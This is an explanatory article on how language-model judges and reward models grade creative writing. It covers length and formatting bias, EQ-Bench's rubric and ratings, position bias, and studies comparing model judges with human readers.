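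Correcting for style can also go too far. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, applied style control to the ArenaHard test. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its unadjusted score from 44.5 to 53.5 but slightly lowered its adjusted score, from 41.7 to 39.8. Asking for more formatting barely changed the unadjusted score (44.9) but lowered the adjusted score by about seven points, to 34.9, so the adjustment penalized formatting that the judge had barely rewarded.

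Developers now also correct for length when scoring creative writing. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports length-controlled scores on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts. The paper's new training method scored 48.3 and a rival that wrote much longer answers scored 46.2, but the margins of error overlapped.

### How biased are model judges now?

Recent measurements of length bias disagree sharply, even for the same judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that experts had compared. They measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, and it was below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, took 50 answers and had a model pad each one to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. A fair judge should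 call each pair a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the padded one:

| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length | Soumik: preference for padded answers | Soumik: preference for formatted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
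| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The studies' different designs probably explain much of their disagreement. Answers in MT-Bench differ in accuracy, relevance and many other ways, so a judge has better reasons than length for choosing one, whereas Soumik's pairs differ in little except padding. Length bias may therefore matter most when two texts are about equally good, as stories from two leading models often are. The near-zero correlations are a little puzzling, because longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge should favour them slightly.

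Soumik found a stronger and more consistent preference for formatting. When shown the same content with and without formatting marks, four of the five judges strongly favoured the formatted version. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is large. Telling the judge to reason step by step reduced the preference but didn't remove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

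Some newer reward models favor concise answers, whereas an older one favored wordy ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct one of two answers to school mathematics problems. The older model, DeBERTa, was right 84% of the time when the correct answer was the wordy one and 50% when it was the concise one. Four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise, and one of them scored 81% on those pairs and 56% on the others. Correcting every judge for a bias toward length would make that model's errors worse.

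Longer answers can score higher without the judge being biased toward length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges marked answers against lists of criteria. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because they covered more of the criteria. But a model whose answers averaged about 520 characters scored no better overall than one whose answers averaged about 230 (the means were 0.868 and 0.875).

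Collecting more verdicts won't remove a real bias. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a statistical model that estimates the judge's biases and the ratings together.

### When style is part of the quality

In a story or a speech, style is part of what the reader is judging. A ghost story may need 900 words to build dread, and a eulogy needs warmth to be good. Correcting scores for length or tone can therefore remove credit for good writing along with the bias.

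Votes alone can't show whether style control has removed a bias toward length or a preference for a quality that needs it. Two groups of readers might both choose the longer ghost story 60% of the time. One group likes length itself and would be just as happy with padding, while the other likes a slow build-up, which takes more words. If the votes and word counts are identical, style control makes the same correction for both groups, but the correction is right only for the first.

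LMSYS warned that longer answers may also have more substance, in ways its analysis can't detect. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that their adjusted rankings agreed more closely with tests of ability that don't use votes than the unadjusted ones did. The rank correlation with one broad index of ability was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The full adjustment also removes credit for a varied vocabulary, which many teachers of writing would call a skill.

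An experiment could separate style from content by changing one and keeping the other fixed. This is easy for formatting, since removing bold from an essay leaves its words unchanged. It is much harder for length, because cutting 300 words from a story also changes its content. In the original pairs in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better text was almost always the longer one. *JudgmentBench* then had a model write weaker texts that were longer than the good ones and asked people to judge again. It concluded that even this could not isolate length bias, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis and rewriting a text to reach a word count may change its quality.

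The case for adjusting is therefore strongest for formatting, weaker for length and weakest for tone. The case for length is stronger when the prompt sets one. If someone asks for a five-minute speech, a text that takes ten minutes to deliver has failed, and the speaker needs a comparison at equal length. Style control also adjusts for word and heading counts but not for clichés, melodrama or overwrought metaphors, so a model that pleases voters with those keeps its advantage. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which at least shows how much a model's place depends on the adjustment.

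### "Correct Looks Better"

A bias in individual verdicts need not change a ranking much. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five sets of questions with known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. They ranked 10 to 27 models on each set by accuracy. Then they hid the correct answers, had a model judge compare pairs of responses, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the same models from those comparisons.

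The two rankings nearly matched on four of the five sets, where the rank correlation was above 0.9 and the rankings disagreed about the order of only 6% to 9% of model pairs. The judge could answer only 4.9% of the factual questions that made up the fifth set, but the rankings still disagreed about only 20% of pairs there, compared with 38% when the same judge marked each answer right or wrong by itself. Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own developer's models improved the match only slightly.

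This is surprising because in about 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. Remeli and Hardt found that the judge often relied on a surface fault they call echo, in which a model keeps repeating itself after giving its final answer. In an experiment on 500 pairs, adding echo to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%, and adding it to the second raised the first answer's chance to 81%. When only one answer was correct, echo had no clear effect. Less accurate models also echoed more, so penalizing echo helped the judge rank the models correctly.

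The result is good evidence that a biased judge can still produce a sound ranking, but it may not carry over to writing. The judge was asked which answer was more likely to be correct. Stories have no correct answer, so every comparison between them resembles the experiment's comparisons between two correct answers, where surface features influenced the judge most. Those features helped in the experiment because they happened to correlate with accuracy, and nobody can check whether length or heavy formatting correlates with literary quality in the same way. Remeli and Hardt limit their claim to tasks with right answers and did not test models that developers had trained to win comparisons.

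Preference can also differ from quality when quality can be checked independently. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to medical cases were systematically longer than the others, and the preference ratings conflicted with separate safety ratings.

The models that Remeli and Hardt ranked also differed widely in ability, and they dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Leading models are much closer together in creative writing, where 7 points separate the top four on Arena. In the 2024 votes, a length advantage of one unit added about 43 points (0.249 × 400 / ln 10). If one of those four models had that advantage over the others and the style-control estimate of length's effect were off by a fifth, the error would be about 9 points, enough to move a model from first place to fourth.

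## How does a language model grade a story?

Two public benchmarks rank models by their fiction and use only language models as judges. Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench Creative Writing, now in its third version, grades each story against a rubric and then compares models in pairs. Lech Mazur's benchmark has models write stories that include a set of required elements, and in 2026 it switched from absolute grades to comparisons. Paech and Mazur decide what the judges read and how to combine the verdicts into a ranking.

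### One chapter, 22 marks

EQ-Bench publishes sample stories with the judge's remarks. One of its prompts, "The Azra Gambit", calls for the next chapter of a science-fiction story about Arthur Neegan, a mining engineer on Mars who finds a precious metal under his land. The chapter must be 1,000 words long, consist mainly of dialogue, read like Isaac Asimov, and include a meeting where an unknown party makes Arthur an offer.

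Paech chose this prompt and 31 others for their difficulty. In version 2 the judge could no longer tell the best models apart, according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes Paech's account. Version 3 therefore concentrates on what models do badly, such as humour, romance, spatial detail and unusual first-person narrators. This spreads out the models' scores, but a model with few weaknesses does not necessarily write the best story.

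Each model answers every prompt three times, producing 96 pieces. Paech fixes the temperature at 0.7 and excludes any word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. The temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word. The model writes each piece in one go, without revising.

In the published sample, an early version of GPT-4 wrote the chapter. The judge first wrote several paragraphs of analysis, describing the dialogue as "somewhat stilted and expository" and criticizing how easily Arthur agrees. It then gave 22 scores, each out of 20. Thirteen were for good qualities, including coherence (15), following instructions (14) and emotional complexity (9). The other nine were for faults, including weak dialogue (8) and purple prose (5), where a lower score is better.

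The marks for good qualities add up to 155 and the marks for faults to 54. Subtracting each fault mark from 20 changes the fault total to 126. The average mark is then (155 + 126) / 22, or 12.77. Multiplying by 5 converts this to 63.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with the 63.8 that EQ-Bench shows.

Paech also chose to weight every criterion equally. Five of them (elegant prose, purple prose, overwrought, amateurish and natural sentence flow) mostly concern the sentences, so style counts about five times as much as following the instructions.

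A single doubtful mark can also affect a story's score. In another sample, GPT-4 wrote about two art students in a darkroom and scored 68.0. The judge wrote that the story "lacks actual dialogue" and gave it 18 for weak dialogue. That is nearly right, but one character speaks three sentences. If the judge had given it an 8, as it did for the Mars chapter, the story would have scored 2.3 points higher.

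### Scoring *The New Yorker*

In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the EQ-Bench rubric to human-written stories. They also scored the stories with their own measure, 100-Endings. After each sentence of a story, one model predicts the ending 100 times and another checks the predictions against the actual ending. The score is the share of wrong predictions, averaged over the story, so it doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the story.

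| Stories | EQ-Bench rubric (0–100) | 100-Endings (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten top models on EQ-Bench | 81.9 | 0.630 |
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 0.765 |
| Amateurs, curated collection | 60.9 | 0.693 |
| Amateurs, uncurated website | 45.8 | 0.656 |

The rubric puts the three groups of human stories in the expected order but places the models above all of them. Sui and colleagues think it implausible that a model's first draft is better than *New Yorker* fiction, and they blame the rubric for leaving out narrative tension. Their argument relies on the magazine's reputation, because they didn't ask readers to compare the two sets. The 3.3-point gap is within the margin of error, about ±4.4 points. But the GPT-5.2 stories that were about as long as the magazine's scored 84.3, a lead too large to be due to chance.

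The evidence for 100-Endings is weaker. A story with an arbitrary ending would also be hard to predict, and a language model may predict other models' stories easily because models write alike. Five experts rated the tension in six generated stories, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measure. With only six stories, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

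### From marks to a rating

EQ-Bench uses the rubric score to give each model a starting rating, then compares it with models that have similar ratings. The judge compares two answers to the same prompt on nine criteria. Most are general, such as originality, insight into character and coherence of plot, but three favour answers that avoid clichés, showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor. The judge marks the winner's margin on each criterion with one to five plus signs.

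To limit length bias, Paech cuts each text to 4,000 characters. In the Mars chapter, the cut comes before anyone makes Arthur the offer the prompt requires. The judge would therefore compare two unfinished chapters, even though its criteria include plot coherence and following the prompt. A chapter that reached the offer sooner would have an advantage. The rubric stage seems to use the whole text, since the judge's remarks on the darkroom story quote its last sentence.

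The contests change the ratings through Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Suppose GPT-4 has 1,000 points and its opponent 1,050, so that GPT-4's expected result is 0.43, where 1 is a win and 0 a loss. In a simplified form of the calculation,

change in rating = K × (result − 0.43)

K is about 14 if the uncertainty in GPT-4's rating is 50 points, and about 53 if it is 100. If a narrow win counts as 0.6 and an overwhelming one as 1, then with an uncertainty of 50 the narrow win would add about 2.4 points to the rating and the overwhelming win about 8. With an uncertainty of 100, the gains would be 9 and 30. The benchmark has to assign a value to each plus sign, and that choice affects every rating.

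Paech then rescales the ratings so that DeepSeek-R1 has 1,500 points and the small model ministral-3b has 200. If their original ratings were 1,450 and 800, rescaling would double every gap. So a 100-point lead on EQ-Bench doesn't imply the 64% win rate that it would on Arena.

By April 2026, EQ-Bench had changed its judge from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, though Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3* still lists the older model. Sui and colleagues examined the project's files and found that Paech had updated the rubric scores but not most of the pairwise ratings, so the pairwise ratings mixed verdicts from two judges. Researchers who run the benchmark themselves may use another judge; *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7. Two published EQ-Bench scores may therefore not be comparable.

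#### The slop score

EQ-Bench also reports a score for slop, the overused words, phrases and constructions that readers recognise as machine-written. The score measures how often a model uses words and phrases typical of language models. Separate columns show how much a model repeats itself and what share of its words have three or more syllables. All three measures are counts, so they don't depend on a judge's taste, but counting phrases can't detect a stock plot.

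Paech warns that the judge may favour slop, in which case a model could have both a high slop score and a high rating. Paech also says that the judge may mark down models that tend to write erotica, and that the benchmark doesn't control for self-preference, a judge's possible tendency to rate its own outputs higher.

### When the order changes the verdict

A model judge may also favour a text because it appears first or second, which is called position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed three small models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Some of those inconsistencies may be random rather than due to position.

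Other tests show a clear preference for one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of them, and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdict depended on the order for 142 pairs, and its preference for one position was much weaker.

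Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, used both orders to separate a judge's preference for a text from its preference for a position. Their judges gave each pair a verdict from +2, strongly in favour of the text shown first, to −2, strongly in favour of the other. If *q* is the preference for story A and *b* is the bias toward whichever text comes first, then

verdict with A first = *q* + *b*

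verdict with B first = −*q* + *b*

Suppose the verdicts are +2 and +1. The bias is half their sum, 1.5, and the preference for A is half their difference, 0.5. The judge chose the first story both times, but by a wider margin when A was first, which shows a slight preference for A. Averaged over 500 pairs, the bias was 0.33 toward the second text for two judges and 0.89 toward the first for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia. When Nemotron compared an answer with itself, it called a tie only 42.3% of the time.

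EQ-Bench runs its contests in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule for combining the two verdicts, which is to accept a story as the winner only if it wins in both orders and otherwise record a tie. This removes the advantage of a favoured position, but it would also discard the slight preference for A in the example above. A strong position bias can hide many such preferences, especially between stories of similar quality.

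Like ordinary ties on Arena, these ties bring the models' ratings closer together. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of stories, model A wins 45 in both orders, model B wins 15 in both orders, and the judge contradicts itself on the other 40. A leads by about 108 points on Arena's scale if each contradiction counts as half a win for each model, and by about 191 if the benchmark leaves the contradictions out.

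When verdicts contradict each other, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random, which gives the same average result as half a win each but adds noise. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the effect of order inside the Bradley–Terry model, much as style control does for length. It doesn't have to treat contradictory verdicts as ties, but the estimate's accuracy depends on its assumption about how order affects the judge.

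Ties can hide real differences in quality. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) told judges to ignore citations when comparing answers. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the cited answer skipped or weakened a step in its reasoning. Two people both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. As the instructions became stricter, the judges stopped choosing the worse answer because of its citations, but they also called ties where the people had seen a clear difference. The experiment shows that a correction can make a judge both less biased and less discerning, though it didn't involve fiction or position bias.

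### Why Mazur dropped absolute grades

Mazur's benchmark originally gave each story an absolute grade. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting, a motivation and a tone. Seven language models judged each story by answering 16 questions about it, and the writing model's score was its average mark out of 10. Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but it doesn't correct for preferences they all share.

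The benchmark now has several model judges compare two stories that had to include the same elements and estimate how much better one is. It corrects for each story's position and combines the margins into a Thurstone-style rating for each model being tested. Thurstone's method resembles Bradley–Terry but assumes that the quality of a model's stories follows a bell curve centered on its rating. If two models' ratings differ by one standard deviation of the difference in quality between their stories, the higher-rated model should win about 84% of the time.

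Comparisons help because model judges use only a small part of a grading scale, which makes it hard to rank strong models whose stories all get an 8. Gondara and colleagues had three models grade 15,406 chat answers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible grades, and 75% to almost 100% of its grades were multiples of five. Two answers picked at random had a 10% to 14% chance of getting the same grade, the same chance as on a scale with only seven to ten equally used grades.

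A judge that gives two answers the same grade may still prefer one when it sees them side by side. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested grading and direct comparison on the same 7,000 pairs. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9% and raised the rate of choosing the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%. According to EQ-Bench, head-to-head comparison is also easier for a judge than numerical scoring.

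Comparing answers can work less well than grading each one separately if the benchmark doesn't control for the order in which answers appear. Gondara and colleagues ran tournaments among the answers to each prompt and always showed the answer listed earlier first. In groups of four, Nemotron picked the first-listed answer as the overall winner 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. For all three judges, the answer graded highest on a scale from 0 to 100 matched a reference model's top choice more often than the tournament winner did.

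Mazur's change also has a drawback, because the new ratings, like Arena's, are relative to the other models in the pool. Suppose the judges put model A two points ahead of B, and B one point ahead of C. Setting the average rating to zero gives A 1.67, B −0.33 and C −1.33. If a new model D joins, three points ahead of A, resetting the average to zero lowers A's rating to 0.5, although its stories haven't changed. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into an index of ability, therefore stopped updating its page and kept the scores from August 2025.

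The old grades from Mazur's benchmark also seem to have measured something different from the other writing rankings. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compared three writing rankings with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.87 for Arena's creative category, 0.77 for EQ-Bench and 0.47 for Mazur's benchmark. Mazur's lower correlation could mean that the stories tested a skill less related to what MMLU-Pro measures, or that the grades were noisier.

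### One number or written reasons

The judges in these benchmarks are general-purpose models following instructions. Developers can instead train a reward model on people's choices and have it output a number or write out reasons.

A scalar reward model reads a prompt and one story and outputs a single number. Developers usually start from a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a score. They then train it on pairs in which people preferred one story, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

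P(chosen story wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen − score of rejected))

loss = −ln P(chosen story wins)

The loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. If the model gives the chosen story 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the formula gives a 69% chance of the right choice and a loss of 0.37. Reversing the scores raises the loss to 1.17, so training changes the model more. As with Arena's ratings, only the difference between scores matters.

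A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Developers can train it to write the right verdict after a pair of stories, or reward it when its reasoning ends in the choice that people made. EQ-Bench's judge also writes its analysis before its marks, but without the special training. Because a language model writes one word after another, the analysis can influence the marks, while an explanation written afterward could only justify them.

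A scalar model is fast and reads each story alone, so it has no position bias. Like any single rating, its scores can't represent circular preferences. It also doesn't show why a story scored badly. A generative model can compare particular scenes or sentences, and a person can check its remarks, as with the dialogue in the darkroom story. But it takes longer, may give a different verdict on a second run, and can have position bias if it reads both stories together. Its stated reasons also may not be what produced the verdict.

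*LitBench* trained two kinds of grader, one that writes out a verdict and one that doesn't, on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories. In 78% of pairs, each kind picked the story that people had preferred, so writing out a verdict did not improve accuracy in that test.

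## Do model judges agree with human readers?

Researchers can test a model judge by showing it pairs of texts that people have already compared and counting how often it picks the same one. Random guessing would match people's choices half the time. In tests on creative writing, judges have matched them 42% to 82% of the time, depending on the judge, the texts and whose choices counted as correct.

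An early study, *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), adapted the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a long-established psychological test, to assess finished stories. Its version has 14 pass/fail tests covering fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten creative writers applied the tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The professionals' stories passed 3 to 10 times as many tests as the models' stories. When language models applied the same tests, none of their verdicts correlated positively with the experts'.

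That result is mostly out of date, because models have improved a lot since 2023. The experts' judgments were also an imperfect standard, since experts often disagree on pass/fail tests of this kind.

### Predicting Reddit's favourites

*LitBench* takes its labels from a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. A small difference in upvotes means little, so the researchers required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a gap of at least 25% between them. Older stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the newer story had more upvotes. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, which average 550 words each. All the stories date from 2023 or later, which reduces the chance that the judges saw them in training.

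This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the rule but still had longer winners, levelled off at 70% and usually chose the longer story. The 43,827 fully cleaned training pairs produced a better model than either.

The researchers tested ten general-purpose models as judges without training them for the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the upvotes most often, at 73.1%, compared with 71.0% for DeepSeek-R1, 70.2% for GPT-4.1 and 58.1% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The best reward models, trained on older stories from the same forum, reached 78%. With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is under two percentage points, so chance doesn't explain their lead. Making a reward model write out its reasons before its verdict lowered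 its accuracy to 72%.

The reward models may have partly learned the taste of one forum. The researchers read 50 pairs themselves and noticed that winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke. They then built a simple model from 32 text features, which predicted 61.2% of the winners. Stories tended to win if they dwelt on the protagonist's thoughts and to lose if they explained an invented world at length, though readers of a fantasy magazine might well vote the other way.

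The reward model performed much worse when people judged new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst for each prompt. Ten to 13 crowd workers then compared each pair, and they chose the story the reward model had rated best 56.4% of the time.

*LitBench* presents this as confirmation that the reward model works on machine-written stories, and 56.4% is better than guessing. But each comparison paired the reward model's first choice out of 64 stories with its last, which should have been the easiest pair to judge. Agreement may have been low because stories written by similar models from one prompt differ little in quality, or because readers disagreed with one another. The 56.4% counts individual readers' choices, whereas an upvote total combines many readers' votes, so it would probably be below 78% even if the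 reward model had judged both sets of stories equally well.

The reward model also did poorly on other people's tests. These were five sets of pairs, largely of machine-written text, including drafts and their edited versions. The model scored between 47% and 54% on four sets and 67% on the fifth. On one of the four, a set of 144 pairs named after *Art or Artifice?*, it was right 68 times.

### Pairs with no obvious mistakes

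*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test that uses pairs of texts in which neither should have an obvious fault. Twenty language models answered prompts in 51 categories, from poetry and fantasy to cover letters and advertisements. The researchers first removed about 15% of the answers because they contained serious grammatical mistakes or factual errors, or ignored the prompt.

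Eleven trained annotators then scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the text was creative enough to publish, and a 1 meant it was correct but formulaic. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

| Type of judge | Models tested | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
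|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| General-purpose models, untrained for the task | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |
| Reward models that reason before the verdict | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

The averages cover both languages, and the last column gives the lowest and highest scores in either language. Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with 81.8% and conclude that judging creative work may require explicit reasoning. But most of the advantage comes from one model, which scored 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The other two reasoning reward models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English.

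Other results also count against the idea that reasoning is what matters. General-purpose models that reason at length did no better in this test than those that don't, and on the Reddit stories, reasoning made a reward model worse. A smaller problem with the published results is that two different scalar models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error.

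Accuracy varied widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the annotators' choice for 80.0% of English poetry pairs but only 34.8% of English script pairs. Those percentages match 20 out of 25 and 8 out of 23, so the score for any one genre is a rough estimate. However, 13 of the 14 general-purpose judges scored below 50% on scripts, so they seem to share preferences that differ from the annotators'.

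#### Why the two tests disagree

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% on Reddit stories is well above the average of 54% on these pairs. Some of the difference may come from removing easy cases. Suppose one text has an obvious weakness in half of all pairs. A judge that chooses correctly in 94% of those pairs and 52% of the others will score 73% overall. Without the obvious pairs, the same judge will score 52%.

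This can't be the whole explanation, because *LitBench* reports few grammatical errors or incoherent plots among the losing stories its researchers read. The annotators also saw large differences between the texts in the harder test, where the preferred English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6. The texts were not strictly matched for length either, so a preference for longer text would probably have helped a judge. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792.

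The two tests also reward different qualities. Forum readers like twists and jokes, which a language model can often recognise. Ying and colleagues told their annotators to mark down rigid templates, such as a subheading at the start of every paragraph. Soumik's experiments showed that several model judges strongly favour such formatting, so on some pairs a judge following its usual preference would have chosen the text the annotators rejected.

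The Reddit texts were also written by people, who vary greatly in skill and style, while the harder test compares texts written by language models. The reward models that reached 78% were trained on the forum's votes, but none of the judges in the harder test were trained on the annotators' scores. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by having the same annotators score both sets of texts.

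### The best of four stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could pick the preferred story from a set of four. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 such sets, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o did best among existing judges, at 66.3%, followed by Grok-3 at 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.8%. Several general reward models did worse than guessing, including one that scored 14.9%.

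A score of 66.3% out of four is better than it sounds. If the three rejected stories are equally strong, an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferred story a strength *s* relative to each of them, and

P(judge picks the preferred story) = *s* / (*s* + 3)

Setting this to 0.663 gives *s* ≈ 5.9, which corresponds to a win rate of 5.9/6.9, or about 86%, when the judge compares two stories. That is well above the best results on the other two tests.

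But model judges helped choose the labels. Four language models ranked the stories in each machine-written set. If their rankings had an average Kendall correlation of at least 0.6, the researchers took the majority's choice and had people verify it. People ranked the stories themselves only when the correlation was lower. A person who checks a proposed winner may accept a story that they would not have picked, so the labels probably favor stories that language models rank highly.

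Existing judges did significantly worse on the sets where a human wrote the preferred story and models wrote the rejected ones. Xia and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on about 100,000 pairs, many of which included human-written stories, and it scored 75.0% on the full benchmark. In about 30,000 of the training pairs, the winner was a human-written story and the loser was a language model's rewrite of it. They checked only 20 examples to confirm that the original was better, so the reward model may have learned partly to recognise human prose.

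Their final experiment avoids that problem because one language model wrote all the stories. It produced 16 for each of about 100 premises, people ranked them, and several reward models each selected one per premise. Readers ranked the new reward model's selection above another reward model's in 68% to 75% of cases and below it in 14% to 26%. This is better evidence of agreement with readers than the benchmark score, but the experiment did not compare the new model with GPT-4o.

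### Perfect marks for machine stories

Model judges do worse at rating stories than at choosing between them. Tutone and colleagues collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 from five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked 115 people to rate the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise, fluency and elaboration (richness of detail). Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories using the same definitions. Neither the people nor the model was told who had written each story.

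| Quality | Readers: human / machine stories | Model judge: human / machine stories | Judge's correlation with readers on human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 / 3.27 | 4.90 / 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 / 3.54 | 4.86 / 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Surprise | 3.20 / 3.07 | 4.77 / 4.90 | 0.01 |

Readers found the two groups of stories about equally creative and gave machine stories significantly higher marks only for elaboration and authenticity. The model judge gave every machine story a perfect score on six of the 11 qualities, including creativity and originality. Its marks on those qualities can't distinguish a good machine story from a bad one, or one language model from another.

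Tutone and colleagues say the judge is strongly biased toward machine-written stories. For creativity, the gap between machine and human stories was almost the same for the judge (0.10) as for readers (0.11), although the judge could not have scored machine stories any higher. The bias is clearer for novelty, where the judge scored machine stories 0.70 points higher than human ones and readers scored them only 0.15 points higher.

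The last column gives Kendall correlations for the human stories only, because the judge's marks for machine stories hardly varied. The correlations are low partly because each story had only about 2.2 ratings on average, too few to cancel out individual tastes. If two readers' ratings typically had a correlation of 0.3, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average reader's taste would have a Kendall correlation of only about 0.5 with averages of so few ratings. A result of 0.23 would then be nearly half of what was possible. Noise in the ratings can't explain the result for surprise, which is almost exactly zero.

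The judge also seems to rate creativity by different criteria than readers do. Readers who found a story creative tended to find it novel, original and surprising. The judge's marks for creativity were most strongly linked to its marks for elaboration and were not linked to surprise. Automatic measures did not match readers' ratings any better. One that checks how much of a story's wording already appears on the web had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings.

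These results come from one judge and from readers who were mostly native Italian speakers. Readers could choose English or Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories. Many readers may have read the human stories in a language model's translation, which would make the two groups of stories seem more alike.

A study with more judges and more ratings of each text found a similar pattern. In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had five people and seven language models rate 200 short Persian literary texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. Many were a single sentence, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". On the human-written texts, the models' average rank correlation with the human raters was 0.40 for originality and 0.34 for creativity, but only 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. On the GPT-3.5 texts, the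 correlation for creativity fell to 0.20.

Modarres and colleagues also tried several common ways to improve agreement: showing judges examples that people had already marked, combining the verdicts of three strong models, and having models debate before deciding. None worked consistently. One-line texts give a judge little evidence, so the figures may not apply to full stories. But judges and people agreed least on attractiveness, which is close to what a reader's vote measures.

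### Professional writers and EQ-Bench

The most direct criticism of a public writing benchmark comes from Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers and gains if they distrust automatic judges. For its Hemingway-bench ranking, professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other writers made over 5,000 comparisons without knowing which model had written each text. The prompts ask for writing such as bedtime stories, emails to landlords and poems in the style of the 1950s Beats. The writers chose between two answers and scored them on eight qualities, including humour, coherence and whether the model had understood what the user really wanted.

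Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places in the original ranking of Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the 35 models with 1,118 points, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1,075. The order just below first place is uncertain because the confidence intervals of the second- and fourteenth-place models overlap.

Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is below the 50% expected from guessing. This is the judge's worst result, so its average agreement could be higher. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so 43% would be consistent with guessing. It would take about 200 pairs to show that the judge did worse than chance.

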